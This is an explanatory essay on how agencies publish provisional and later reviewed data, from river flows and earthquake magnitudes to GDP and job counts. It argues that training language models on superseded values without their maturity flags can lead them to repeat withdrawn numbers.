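# Provisional and Curated Data in AI Training Sets

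## What makes a record provisional, and how training uses records

Scientific and statistical agencies publish many of their numbers twice. They first release a value quickly, with a notice that it may change, then publish another after staff have checked the instruments, added late data or redone the calculation. River flows, economic growth, earthquake magnitudes and disease counts all go through some version of this process. Both values remain in databases, news stories and archived web pages, where the early value sometimes appears without its notice. The companies that build large language models (the programs behind chatbots) gather training text from all of these places.

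A hypothetical example shows how the two values arise. Suppose a northern river floods in January, and within the hour the agency that runs the river gauge releases a peak flow of 4,200 cubic metres per second. Months later, the agency approves the record at 3,600, because its staff have found that ice in the channel had raised the water level. Ice also does this in real rivers, which can make flow estimates based on water level too high.

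A gauge of this kind measures the height of the water, and software converts the height into a flow using a curve that hydrologists have fitted to earlier measurements in open water. Ice makes this conversion inaccurate. It slows the water, so the same flow needs a larger cross-section and the level rises. Ice further downstream can also raise the level by backing the water up. Environment and Climate Change Canada's *Ice Conditions Warning* cautions users of its real-time site that the true flow in such conditions is generally lower than the curve gives. The height reading may still be accurate, as the US Geological Survey (USGS) points out about its own gauges. The error in the 4,200 therefore came from the conversion, not the height measurement.

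A provisional record is a value that a publisher releases before finishing its review and declares open to revision, such as the 4,200. A curated record is a value that has passed the publisher's review, such as the 3,600. Agencies also call curated records approved, reviewed, verified or definitive. The 4,200 is also the first release, which economists call the first print, meaning the earliest value published for that event or period. The 3,600 is the final value, meaning the most recent reviewed value for the same event or period, though the agency may still correct it. Later releases can also be provisional. For example, US statisticians publish three preliminary estimates of each quarter's gross domestic product (GDP), and the third is still provisional.

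A maturity flag is any mark that shows how far a record has come through review, such as a status code beside the number, a version name, or a written notice. The USGS's *Provisional Data Statement* is a written notice that describes the data as "subject to revision" and warns that review may change them substantially. Records can stay provisional for a long time. In its *Provisional Data Disclaimer*, the USGS treats real-time records as provisional for the current year and at least six months of the previous year.

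A vintage is a dataset as it stood on a given date. The Philadelphia Fed's *Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists* contains vintages of the main US economic series. In the invented case, a February vintage of the gauge's record lists the January flood at 4,200, and an October vintage lists it at 3,600. A vintage usually mixes records of different ages, which therefore have what Clements and Galvão (2018) call "varying degrees of data maturity". The February vintage would list the unreviewed January peak in the same column as peaks from ten years earlier that hydrologists had checked years before.

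### What a revision is not

A revision replaces an estimate with a better-supported estimate of the same quantity. The American Statistical Association's *Understanding the Federal Statistical System* lists the usual causes in official statistics: data that arrive after the deadline, periodic re-anchoring of survey estimates to a full count, and updated corrections for seasonal patterns. In the invented river example, 4,200 and 3,600 are both estimates of the same day's peak. Two numbers that seem to describe the same fact can also differ for several other reasons.

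Sometimes two figures differ because the world has changed. If the river runs at 3,600 on Monday and 2,900 on Thursday, both figures are right for their day. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of web pages that count 35, 37 or 38 countries with same-sex marriage, depending on when someone wrote them. An outdated number was true when it came out, but the 4,200 never was, because the river never carried that much water.

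Measurement uncertainty also differs from revision. An uncertainty band describes how far a value may lie from the truth, whereas a publisher makes a revision by withdrawing one value and replacing it with another. Two hydrologists who measure the same flow on the same afternoon might get 3,550 and 3,650, and neither result supersedes the other. The size of the gap between two values does not show whether one is a revision of the other. A 15 percent band around 4,200 reaches down to 3,570, so it includes 3,600, even though 3,600 is a revision.

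A changed definition can look much like a revision in a table. Suppose the agency used to report the highest momentary flow in a flood and now reports the highest daily average, so the entry for January goes from 3,600 to 3,100 without any correction. Cattan and colleagues have a useful test for a related class, which they call complementary information. They ask whether one person could accept both answers at the same time. With the definitions written out, a person can accept both 3,600 and 3,100, but not both 4,200 and 3,600 as the same momentary peak. The distinction is less clear in economics, where an updated seasonal adjustment changes published figures even if no new facts about that month have come in.

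Fraud and misinformation differ from revision in what the publisher knew and disclosed. A seller of flood pumps who posts that the river reached 6,000, knowing that no gauge recorded it, is spreading misinformation. The agency that released 4,200 gave its best reading and attached a warning. A correction notice alone may not show which kind of error it corrects. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) matched retracted papers against a large collection of scientific articles that developers use for training. Among the matches, retraction notices cited errors or unreliable results for 27 percent, paper mills or manipulated peer review for 22 percent, and falsified or fabricated data for 7 percent. These shares overlap because notices often give several reasons.

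Researchers who study conflicting sources have not yet given revisions their own category. Cattan and colleagues sorted the search results for 458 queries into five categories, and their annotators never needed the "Other" option. They took this as a sign that the scheme was comprehensive, but their queries came from collections about fast-changing facts and debated questions, where revised official figures may seldom come up. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses six types, including temporal conflict and misinformation, but none for revisions. Under either scheme, the 4,200 would have to count as outdated or as misinformation. Treating it as outdated leads to the rule "prefer the newer source", which often gives the right number. But a journalist who writes about the flood in December from old clippings will repeat the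 4,200 on a new page.

The US Treasury's September 2013 bulletin gave figures for American liabilities to foreigners in March, May and June 2013, and the December issue gave revised figures for the same months. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a test of AI agents on questions about these bulletins, reports that the agents often stopped at the first plausible value they found, even when told to use the most recently published one. The agents read the documents while answering, so the result is about search and doesn't show what models learn in training.

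### Good early values and wrong reviewed ones

Provisional records are useful because they are available early, and they can also be accurate. An hour after the peak, 4,200 is the only figure available to the people deciding whether to evacuate a town. *Measuring Macroeconomic Uncertainty* (2020) treats the first published US GDP growth rate as a forecast of the rate published three years later, and finds that none of the alternative forecasts it tried was more accurate. According to the American Statistical Association, the quarterly estimates get the direction of change in real GDP right 95 percent of the time, and correctly place growth above, near or below trend about 78 percent of the time.

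Even a figure labeled "final" may be revised later. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) counts the revisions to US economic series and finds that 99.1 percent of real GDP observations change at least once, with about ten revisions each on average. Unemployment rate observations average only about two.

A curated value can also stay wrong for decades. On December 13, 1921, the Skagit River in Washington State flooded, and two years later a USGS hydrologist, James Stewart, estimated the peak at 240,000 cubic feet per second. The USGS's *Scientific Investigations Report 2007–5159* (2007) says that a 1949 recalculation indicated the peak had probably been 6.2 percent lower, but the agency kept the published number because its guideline was to revise only for differences above 10 percent and the estimate already had error bands of 15 percent. In 2007 the agency lowered the figure by 5 percent, to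 228,000. By then, engineers were using the old value to calculate the size of a once-in-a-century flood.

The Skagit case also shows how one wrong value can lead to others. The USGS had estimated the floods of 1897, 1909 and 1917 by extending its height-to-flow curve through the 1921 measurement, so an overestimate in 1921 affected all three. This is a coherent error, meaning a wrong value that recurs across many documents, either identically or by one rule. Random errors, such as typing mistakes, tend to cancel out when someone compares enough copies, but coherent errors agree with each other, so a reader who checks one document against another will find the wrong value confirmed.

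There are other cases like Skagit, although they come from a set of extreme floods that are hard to measure. When the USGS reexamined 30 extraordinary US floods, its new peak values for five of them differed from the published ones by more than about 10 percent. Two more were debris flows, for which the original method was unsuitable. A reviewed record is therefore better supported than the provisional one and usually a better guide, but it can still be wrong.

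### How a language model trains on records

A language model first learns to predict words from a body of text called the training corpus. In this stage, called pretraining, the model assigns probabilities to what comes next in a stretch of text. Software then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, so that the actual continuation becomes a little more probable. The process repeats over an enormous quantity of text. If one passage reads "the January flood peaked at 4,200", the adjustment makes 4,200 more probable in that context, and if another passage gives 3,600, the adjustment for that passage favours 3,600 instead. The procedure does not check either figure against the gauge or the agency's current record. A maturity flag can help only if it is in the text, close enough to the number for the model to connect the two.

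Researchers disagree about whether such a system believes anything. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues from the training procedure that if models have any implicit beliefs, these are about statistical correlations between tokens, the fragments of text they process. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single inferred number, read as a degree of belief, could predict a model's answers. They put 16 differently framed requests to each model about each of 500 cases in three domains, such as whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease, and held back some of the answers to test the predictions. For highly capable models, the number ranked the held-back answers correctly in roughly 80 to 95 percent of comparisons, but it did much worse for weaker models.

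Here, a model's belief means only the answer it gives consistently across differently worded questions, with no claim about inner experience. A model believes the January peak was 4,200 if it gives that figure, agrees that the peak passed 4,000, and calculates that it was 700 above an earlier flood of 3,500. A model that wavers between the two values has no belief about the peak. Smolin and Wilder studied yes-or-no unknowns, so applying their result to remembered statistics is an inference. Models may often have no belief about obscure facts. Gracia asked five models 59 questions about officially corrected passages, and 57 percent of the answers gave neither the original version nor the corrected one. The test used only one wording per question, so it could not show whether the answers were consistent enough to count as beliefs.

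After pretraining, developers adjust the model further by rewarding some outputs over others. Where a question has a checkable answer, they can do this automatically with a reward label, the reference answer against which a program scores the model's output. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, describe a common version. The model produces a group of answers to one question, and each answer earns 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it does not. The software then computes a score, called the advantage, for each answer:

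advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

Now suppose that someone wrote the question "What was the peak flow in January?" in February and copied the label, 4,200, from the agency's own site. By autumn it is a superseded label, meaning a reward label from a provisional record that the publisher has since revised. The reviewed value is 3,600. Of the model's 16 answers, 12 are 3,600 and four are 4,200, so the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each 4,200 gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each 3,600 about −0.58, so this step pushes the model away from the reviewed value. The example doesn't show how often real reward labels are out of date in this way.

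An engineer who asks such a model about the flood, perhaps to size a bridge, wants the best current estimate of the flow, but the model's training has favoured agreement with a number the agency has withdrawn. Misalignment is a gap of this kind between what a system is trained to pursue and what its developers or users want from it, though it is debatable whether so mundane a case counts. The claim at issue is that training language models on provisional values without their maturity flags, both as text and as reward labels, leads them to believe and repeat numbers that the publishers have since replaced, and that developers have overlooked this source of misalignment.

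## How earth-science agencies mark data maturity

Earth-science agencies mark data maturity in two main ways. Some attach a status to each record and change it as the review progresses, as with river-gauge records and earthquake catalogues. Others publish a whole dataset early and a final version months or years later, as with rainfall maps and reconstructions of past weather. A few datasets use both methods.

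### From the river gauge to the website

At a typical USGS site, a sensor records the water level every 15 minutes. If the site has telemetry, which transmits readings automatically, a reading can reach the agency's public website within minutes, according to the USGS introduction to its water data. Software also calculates a daily value from the day's readings. The agency's monthly and annual statistics use only approved daily values, so a river's average flow for March on the statistics pages is based on reviewed data, unlike a figure for yesterday's flow.

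For a long time, USGS hydrologists published only approved daily values, up to a year and a half after collecting them, according to the agency's *Policy for the timely correction of time-series data displayed on the NWISWeb* (2014). NWISWeb was the agency's public water data site. In a 1972 study of real-time data for the Columbia Basin, the USGS wrote that it knew little about how accurate such data could be. Its historical records were accurate because staff corrected them, sometimes a year or more after the event, using weather records, direct flow measurements and comparisons with nearby gauges.

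Today, software does the first check, holding back improbable values until someone can verify them, according to the USGS provisional notice. Larsen (2010), in *Continuous Records Processing of all Water Time Series Data*, also told the agency's offices to have a hydrographer check real-time data for gross instrument errors within one day. These checks can catch a broken sensor or a garbled transmission. They are less likely to catch a conversion error like the one behind the 4,200, because the water level itself looks plausible.

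To find that kind of error, hydrographers measure the river's flow directly. If their measurement differs from the website's value by more than the measurement's margin of error, the 2014 policy requires the office to correct the website within two business days or take the values down. The agency introduced the rule because many offices had kept displaying values for weeks or months despite knowing they were wrong. In one case from February 2014, a hydrographer measured a flow about 90 percent below the figure on the website, and the uncorrected values were already more than 90 days old. The agency chose this case to illustrate the problem, so errors this large may not be typical.

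The agency had also started running a daily program that compares displayed flows with measured ones. The number of large disagreements nationwide then fell by nearly 80 percent. Some of the remaining disagreements were harder to see because some staff had marked valid measurements as "not used" to keep the program from flagging their sites.

Under the policy, staff replace the flow on the website with a separate "ice" label as soon as they consider the record affected, and keep the label there until ice no longer backs up the water. If the river in the invented example were American and staff had noticed the ice in time, the website would have shown the label instead of a January peak of 4,200. But the USGS found that some offices had left the wrong flows online with only a general warning about ice, even after measurements had confirmed the problem. At the time of the policy, the label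 also hid the staff's provisional estimates of daily winter flow until they were approved.

### How hydrographers review a flow record

The USGS's *Procedures for Processing, Approving, Publishing, and Auditing Time-Series Records for Water Data* (2017) assigns the two steps of formal review to different people. An analyst, often the hydrographer who visits the site, works through a stretch of the record and writes up the corrections. A second hydrographer then approves the analysis or sends it back with a list of problems.

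The USGS's *Process of Analyzing, Approving and Auditing of Stage-Discharge Streamflow Records* describes the analyst's tasks. The analyst compares the recorded water levels with readings from a reference gauge at the site, removes faulty values and identifies periods with ice. If a survey shows that the gauge has moved, the analyst corrects all the levels recorded since the move. The analyst then checks whether the height-to-flow curve still fits recent measurements, and adjusts or redraws it if the channel has changed. For gaps and icy periods, the analyst estimates the flow. The analyst also compares the result with the record from another gauge, and checks the highest water level against an independent device before settling on a peak flow. In the invented case, 4,200 would become 3,600 during this analysis.

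The second hydrographer goes over the same points using the USGS's *Approval Guidance*, a checklist with 16 headings. Among other things, the hydrographer checks whether recent measurements cover the full range of flows in the record. This matters most for floods, which are hard to measure as they happen. Any correction to the water level of more than 0.03 feet, about 9 millimetres, needs a detailed explanation. If the survey of the gauge's height is overdue, the approver should withhold approval until someone has done it. When the two hydrographers can't agree, a senior colleague decides.

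Inside the agency, a record is "working", "analyzed" or "approved". The public website labels both working and analyzed records "Provisional", so a reader can't tell whether a flow is a raw reading from ten minutes ago or a fully analyzed value waiting for a second signature. The January peak could change from 4,200 to 3,600 and keep the same label.

In downloaded data, the label is a one-letter code, P for provisional or A for approved, which developers of specialised models use. *HydroGEM* (2025), a model that finds and corrects errors in streamflow records, was trained on records coded A from 3,724 US gauges. Because each value still had its code, the developers could identify the approved records, treat them as clean data, and add artificial errors for the model to repair.

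### How long approval takes, and what happens afterwards

The USGS's *Clarification of Water Mission Area Policy on Continuous Records Processing* (2017) sets a limit of 150 days for the agency's offices to approve a record from most sites. The limit is 240 days for sites that need more data, such as rivers with unstable beds, and a few special cases can wait until June 1 of the following year. Some offices had put all or most of their icy sites in the slower groups, partly because weather data used to take about three months to arrive. By 2017 the data came within days, and the agency told offices to justify each site in those groups individually. It still accepted ice as a reason where, for example, staff could not safely walk out onto the river to measure.

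The limits are targets that some records miss. According to the USGS's *Continuous data availability statement*, the website shows unapproved readings for no more than three years, and people who need older ones should contact the local office. Other readings are never approved. At some sites, the agency measures rainfall or water level only to support its daily operations, shows the readings for 120 days and typically does not intend to publish them. Anyone who copied such a reading has a provisional record with no curated version to compare it with.

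The notice on provisional data advises users to think carefully before relying on the data for decisions about safety or large sums of money, and it disclaims liability for the consequences. On its water-quality site, the USGS adds that provisional data are "not citable" until it has reviewed and approved them. But the agency wrote in its 2014 policy that users often expect data flagged as provisional to be as accurate as approved data.

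Approved values can change as well. The USGS (2017) requires staff to revise an approved value when they find an error larger than twice the value's accepted uncertainty. For smaller errors, the local office decides. If the accepted uncertainty of the approved 3,600 were 8 percent, staff would have to revise it only for an error of more than 16 percent, or 576 cubic metres per second. The local office could therefore keep the 3,600 even if new evidence pointed to 3,200. Some types of data have stricter limits. Senior staff audit streamflow records for errors at least every 15 months.

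When staff revise an approved record, they must publish the period affected, the date of the revision and the reason for it. For individual measurements, such as water samples, they must also give the previous value. The policy does not require this for continuous series such as streamflow, so someone who finds an old flow in a news story may not be able to confirm from the revision notice that the agency withdrew that number. If staff correct a water level, they mark every flow calculated from it as "revised", even if the flow itself did not change.

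### An earthquake whose magnitude rose from 8.0 to 8.8

Earthquake catalogues also give each record a status, but a person usually looks at the record much sooner. The USGS's *ComCat Event Terms*, a guide to the agency's earthquake catalogue, lists a "status" field for every event and another for the time of the last update. "Automatic" means that software posted the event and nobody has checked it. "Reviewed" means that a person has looked at it, which can involve anything from a quick check that the earthquake is real to a careful reanalysis.

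The agency's earthquake centre aims to release information about large earthquakes in less than 20 minutes. According to the USGS's *National Earthquake Information Center (NEIC)*, "large" means magnitude 5 or above in most of the world, with lower thresholds in the United States. Sometimes the centre releases an earthquake late because the software calculated a magnitude below the threshold and a seismologist later raised it above.

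An earthquake struck off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula at 23:24 UTC on July 29, 2025. The USGS gives its magnitude as 8.8, tied for the sixth-largest recorded by modern instruments, but the first published values were lower. McCreery's *PTWC Response as a PTWS TSP* lists the messages the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center sent to countries around the Pacific. The first, 9 minutes and 39 seconds after the earthquake, gave a magnitude of 8.0. The second gave 8.7 after about 52 minutes, and the seventh gave 8.8 after almost seven hours. The 8.7 accompanied a forecast based on the center's own analysis, while the 8.8 came from the USGS. These are the times of the tsunami messages, so the USGS catalogue may have changed earlier.

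These steps are larger than they look, because magnitude is a logarithmic scale. Seismologists calculate it from the seismic moment, which is the area of fault that slipped multiplied by the average distance it slipped and by the stiffness of the rock:

magnitude = (2/3) × (log₁₀ of the moment in newton-metres − 9.1)

A rise of 0.8 in magnitude multiplies the moment by 10 to the power of 1.2, or about 16, so the moment implied by the first release was about one-sixteenth of the current catalogue value. Most of the correction came in the step from 8.0 to 8.7, which multiplied the moment by about 11. The last step, from 8.7 to 8.8, added about 40 percent.

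The revision changed the tsunami alerts for people on the coast. The National Tsunami Warning Center's *By the numbers* shows that the center put the western Aleutian Islands under an advisory at 23:35, when it estimated the magnitude at 8.0. At 00:19, with the estimate at 8.7, it raised the advisory to a warning and extended the advisory area farther east.

The first estimate was low mainly because very large earthquakes take time to rupture. The USGS reports that this fault kept breaking for about three and a half minutes. The fastest methods rely on the first waves to arrive, which do not capture the full size of such a long rupture. More reliable methods use slower waves, with periods of several minutes, and seismologists have to wait for these to reach enough stations. Yin, Allstadt and colleagues (2026) add in *Rapid characterization of the 2025 Mw 8.8 Kamchatka, Russia earthquake*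 that little public data was available from close to the source, which made the rapid analysis harder.

For the very largest earthquakes, revisions tend to go upward. The USGS first put the 2011 Tohoku earthquake in Japan at magnitude 7.9 and now lists it at 9.1. Eos' *Magnitude 8.8 Earthquake Strikes Western Pacific* describes such adjustments as not unusual for large earthquakes. Revisions for ordinary earthquakes can go in either direction and are usually much smaller.

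A public web archive has kept two of the alert emails that the USGS sent about an earthquake off Kamchatka. The USGS's *(M8.0) off the east coast of the Kamchatka Peninsula, Russia* (2025) is headed "preliminary report" and states that a seismologist has reviewed the event. The USGS's *(M8.7) off the east coast of the Kamchatka Peninsula, Russia* (2025) has the same heading and statement, plus a line saying that the event has been revised. Both archive pages show the time of the earthquake instead of the time the email was sent. A reader who finds only the first email sees a magnitude of 8.0 and a statement that a seismologist has reviewed the event, with no notice of the revision.

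The magnitude 8.0 estimate was still provisional, because the agency had not finished its review and had labelled the report preliminary. In the earthquake system, "reviewed" can mean that a seismologist checked the report within minutes, under pressure to get a warning out, whereas a second hydrographer approves streamflow data only at the end of a review that takes months.

The earthquake's record also has a single status for all its numbers, although some take longer to settle than others. OceanExpert's *PTWS Post-event Brief* (2025) reports that the first tsunami message used a depth of 74 kilometres and that a later USGS value was 35 kilometres. The two archived emails give 19 and 18 kilometres. Magnitudes also differ between agencies. The International Seismological Centre, which collects readings from networks around the world, lists the Kamchatka earthquake at 8.7, and Geoscience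 Australia lists it at 8.6. These are separate estimates, not outdated versions of the 8.8.

The earthquake catalogue replaces the main magnitude on an earthquake's page when a better one is available, but it keeps the earlier solutions. Researchers can request these through its query service to reconstruct how an estimate developed. The USGS has no comparable public archive for provisional streamflow, where corrected values overwrite the old ones.

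### Datasets with early and final versions

Some agencies release an entire dataset more than once, with a planned delay between releases. A well-known example in climate science is ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. ERA5 is a reanalysis, which combines past observations with a weather model to estimate hourly conditions across the globe, including places without instruments. The centre releases a preliminary version, ERA5T, about five days after the date it describes. The final version follows after two to three months and overwrites ERA5T.

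The delay before final release gives ECMWF time to check the preliminary data, ERA5T, for serious faults. In most months it has found none and released the same values as final ERA5 data. The final values for September to December 2021 differ because ECMWF corrected how the system had used some snow observations. In the main file format, version code 0005 marks ERA5T and 0001 marks the final data. A chart or news article based on the file will normally name only ERA5.

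IMERG, NASA's half-hourly rainfall dataset, combines measurements from many satellites and comes in three versions, each calculated differently. NASA releases the Early Run about four hours after the rain, the Late Run after about 14 hours and the Final Run after about three and a half months. To estimate rainfall between two satellite passes, the Early Run can only carry the last image forward, while the Late Run can also work backward from the next pass. The Final Run then adjusts the estimates to match monthly totals from rain gauges. This adjustment can raise or lower the estimates depending on the region, so early totals aren't consistently too high or too low.

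All three runs stay available under separate names, so early and final values are easy to compare, but the archived Early Run may differ from what people saw at the time. When NASA improves its method, it recalculates past years, and the Early Run now includes dates from before IMERG existed. The date of an observation therefore doesn't show when its value was calculated. Researchers who build forecasting models face a related problem. The weather data behind *RiverFormer* (2026), a model that predicts river flow, included IMERG but no archived real-time versions, so its tests could not fully recreate the data a forecaster would have had.

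The Argo programme marks both the maturity and the quality of its data in the same file. Its roughly 4,000 floats drift through the oceans, sink to about 2,000 metres and measure temperature and salinity on the way back up. Argo normally publishes each profile within 24 hours, after automatic tests. About a year later, an oceanographer compares the float's salinity with high-quality measurements from the same area and decides whether the sensor has drifted. The result is called delayed-mode data. A letter in the file marks the data as real-time (R) or delayed-mode (D), and a number rates each measurement's quality from 1 (good) to 4 (bad).

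Argo keeps the original measurement alongside the adjusted one. Certain production batches of sensors drifted toward readings that were too salty, and the delayed-mode adjustment lowers those salinity values. Argo aims for an accuracy of 0.01 on the standard salinity scale, so even a drift of a few hundredths is a problem for someone calculating whether the ocean is becoming fresher.

Revisions are larger for the indices that describe magnetic storms. Dst, an hourly index, measures how far a storm weakens the Earth's magnetic field near the equator, in nanotesla (nT). A more negative value means a stronger storm. A data centre in Kyoto publishes a real-time Dst almost at once, a provisional version after staff have screened the data, and a final version several years later, once the observatories have finished their own corrections. For the storm of November 20, 2003, the provisional minimum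 was −472 nT and the final one is −422, a change of about a tenth. For October 30 of that year, the minimum went from −401 to −383. The great storm of May 2024 had a real-time minimum of −412 and a provisional one of −406.

In all three cases the later value indicated a weaker storm, though three famous storms can't establish a general pattern. Early values can also remain in the literature after they are revised. Space scientists published many papers about the 2003 storms before the final index came out, and those papers still give −472.

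Kp, the other widely used index, goes through fewer stages. It rates magnetic activity over three-hour periods on a scale from 0 to 9, using data from 13 observatories. The German research centre GFZ issues a "nowcast" soon after each period and a definitive value some weeks later. GFZ's main data file has a column that shows whether each day's Kp is definitive.

For satellite products, agencies apply the maturity label to the method. After a launch, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) rates each product, such as sea surface temperature or cloud height, as beta, provisional or fully validated. A beta product has had minimal testing and may contain large errors. Scientists have compared a limited set of a provisional product's values with independent measurements and found the product good enough for many uses. Full validation requires tests over a wide range of places,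 seasons and conditions. NASA uses similar levels. When a product moves up a level, the new rating covers data produced from then on, and earlier data stay unchanged unless the agency reprocesses the archive.

The table below compares the systems. The delays are typical or planned ones, and individual records can take longer.

| Data | Delay: early, then later | Who or what reviews it | Form of the flag | Does the early version stay available? |
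|---|---|---|---|---|
| USGS streamflow | Minutes; then 150 or 240 days, or longer | Analyst, then a second hydrographer | Label on the website and letter code (P or A) | No, corrections overwrite it |
| USGS earthquakes | Minutes; then hours to weeks | Seismologist | Status field and wording in alerts | Yes, through the query service |
| ERA5 reanalysis | 5 days; then 2–3 months | Staff of the European centre, who check for serious faults | Version code in the file | No, the final version overwrites it |
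| IMERG rainfall | 4 hours; 14 hours; then 3.5 months | Mainly added data and an adjustment to rain gauges | Name of the product | Yes, but NASA recalculates past years |
| Argo floats | 24 hours; then about a year | Automatic tests, then an oceanographer | Letter for the mode (R, A or D) and quality numbers | Yes, beside the adjusted value |
| Dst index | About an hour; months or more; then several years | Data centre in Kyoto and the observatories | Name of the version | Usually not on the main pages |
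| Kp index | Soon after each 3-hour period; then weeks | GFZ | Column in the data file | Not in the main file |
| NOAA satellite products | Months to years after launch for each level | Validation scientists and a review panel | Rating of the whole product | Yes, until the agency reprocesses it |

### What "provisional" means in each system

"Provisional" means different things at different agencies. The USGS labels a streamflow value provisional from when it appears on the website until a second hydrographer approves it. The Kyoto centre calls Dst values real-time before screening and provisional after it. NOAA promotes a satellite product from beta to provisional when the method works well enough for many purposes, but the label does not commit the agency to revising any particular number.

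Agencies that measure rivers use the word "provisional" loosely, for data that have had different amounts of review. The National Weather Service's archive of hourly flows, *USGS Provisional Observed Hourly Streamflow Data*, contains values that include some of the USGS's corrections but that the USGS has not approved. The weather service then made some basic checks of its own, comparing the hourly values with approved daily flows. The State of Oregon, which runs its own gauges, reviews its data again after each water year ends on September 30. By then, some records have preliminary flows that staff have reviewed once and others have no calculated flow at all, but Oregon treats all of them as provisional.

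Agencies also use "preliminary" inconsistently. The word describes both ERA5T, which usually turns out to be identical to the final version, and the Kamchatka email that gave a magnitude of 8.0. The USGS calls its finished earthquake bulletin the *Preliminary Determination of Epicenters* because seismologists regard the International Seismological Centre's bulletin, which comes out about two years after the events, as the final global record.

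The same code can mean different things in different datasets. In a USGS streamflow file, the letter A means that two hydrographers have examined and approved the record. In an Argo file, A means that software has adjusted the values in real time, usually by applying a correction from earlier in the float's life, and that no oceanographer has examined the profile yet.

Suppose a developer cleaned a collection of scientific data by deleting everything labelled "provisional" and keeping everything labelled "reviewed". This would delete streamflow records that an analyst had fully corrected and several years of screened Dst values, but keep the magnitude of 8.0 for Kamchatka. To do better, the developer would need a separate rule for each agency's labels, and the text would have to show which agency each number came from.

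## How economics, medicine and biology mark data maturity

US economic statistics go through more rounds of revision than most earth-science data, and public archives keep many of the old values. Molecular biologists grade the evidence behind each database entry, and most entries never reach the top grade. Medicine uses separate labels for death counts, unreviewed papers and withdrawn papers.

### Three estimates of each quarter's GDP

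The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which calculates US GDP, publishes an advance estimate about 30 days after each quarter ends, a second estimate after about 60 days and a third after about 90. *The Reliability of BEA Statistics* (BEA, 2026) explains that the most complete sources, such as tax records, can take months or years to arrive, so the agency starts from partial data and adds the rest as it comes in.

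The Bureau of Economic Analysis lowered its estimate of GDP growth for the last quarter of 2025 twice. *GDP (Advance Estimate), 4th Quarter and Year 2025* (2026) put growth at 1.4 percent, *GDP (Second Estimate), 4th Quarter and Year 2025* (2026) cut this to 0.7 percent, and the third estimate was 0.5 percent. These are annual rates, meaning the growth that would result if the economy kept up the quarter's pace for a year. The total drop of 0.9 percentage points was larger than the average difference of 0.52 points between advance and third estimates from 2000 to 2024. The bureau reports that these differences have been getting smaller.

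Even after the third estimate, the Bureau of Economic Analysis revises roughly the last five years of data every fall. About every five years it also makes a comprehensive update, which its guidance describes as wider in scope and more likely to change definitions. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (2023) found that from 1996 to 2022 the advance estimate differed from the third by 0.6 points on average, and from the latest available figure by 1.2 points. Some of the 1.2-point difference comes from new definitions and methods, so it overstates how far the advance estimates were from what they were meant to measure.

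A figure can still change after two estimates agree. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026) put GDP growth for the second quarter of 2026 at 1.5 percent in both its advance and second estimates. On September 30, its *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) raised the figure to 2.2 percent. The agency had scheduled its annual update for the same day, so the increase may reflect more than the usual late data.

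The names of the estimates have also changed. According to a 1993 article by the Bureau of Economic Analysis, "preliminary" meant a quarter's first estimate before 1988 and its second from July of that year. "Final" meant the second estimate before 1974 and the third after 1988. The agency has since dropped both words for these estimates, but other writers still use them. The Roosevelt Institute's *Why Economic Data Revisions Mean Better Statistics* (2025) calls the second and third estimates "Preliminary" and "Final", and Fox Business' *US economy grew at 0.5% in fourth quarter* calls the 0.5 percent figure a "final reading".

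Events can also change the names of estimates. After the government shutdown of autumn 2025, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (2025) cancelled the advance estimate of third-quarter GDP and published only two estimates, called "initial" and "updated". A program that sorts GDP figures by the name of the estimate would need to account for the year and the writer's naming habits.

### Monthly and yearly revisions of job numbers

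The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) estimates the number of US payroll jobs outside farming. It surveys about 121,000 businesses and government agencies each month, publishes a first estimate, and revises it in each of the next two months as late answers arrive.

Some of these revisions are large. On August 1, 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its figure for job growth in May from 139,000 to 19,000 and its figure for June from 147,000 to 14,000, according to The Journalist's Resource's *How and why the Bureau of Labor Statistics revises US job numbers*. The agency's report *The Employment Situation* (2026), published the following February, revised the June figure again, from a loss of 13,000 jobs to a loss of 20,000.

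President Trump fired the head of the agency on the day of the August release and called the numbers "rigged", without giving evidence. The Journalist's Resource puts the survey's margin of error for a first estimate at plus or minus 136,000 jobs, at 90 percent confidence. The cut to May's figure was smaller than that. After both monthly revisions, the margin is still 115,000, so the extra survey responses make the estimate only a little more precise.

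Once a year, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) replaces its survey estimate of jobs in March with a nearly complete count, a step called benchmarking. *BLS Establishment Survey National Estimates Revised to Incorporate March 2024 Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method. Employers' unemployment insurance records cover about 97 percent of the jobs, and other records supply the rest. For the months since the previous benchmark, the agency assumes that the error built up at a steady rate. An overestimate of 862,000 jobs over 12 months comes to about 72,000 a month, so the agency would lower the figure for September, halfway through, by about 431,000. The revised September figure therefore depends partly on this assumption, unlike the March figure, which comes from the count.

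The preliminary benchmark revision for March 2025 was unusually large. On September 9, 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2025) estimated that the survey had overstated employment by 911,000 jobs, or 0.6 percent. The average benchmark revision over the previous ten years, ignoring direction, was 0.2 percent. The agency's early research suggested that the overstatement arose mainly because businesses had reported more jobs to the survey than in their tax records, and because businesses that didn't respond had fewer jobs than those that did.

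The Bureau of Labor Statistics left its official figures unchanged until the final benchmark. For five months, they put employment in March 2025 at about 159.3 million, while a separate release gave the agency's estimate of the error. On February 11, 2026, the agency's *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026) gave the final revision as −862,000 jobs, or −0.5 percent. With seasonal adjustment, the revision was −898,000, which lowered the March figure to about 158.4 million. The agency also cut its estimate of job growth during 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000.

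The preliminary benchmark has no seasonal adjustment, so 911,000 should be compared with 862,000, a difference of 49,000. Comparing it with 898,000 would understate the error as 13,000. The preliminary figure had been much further off the year before, as HR Brew (2025) noted.

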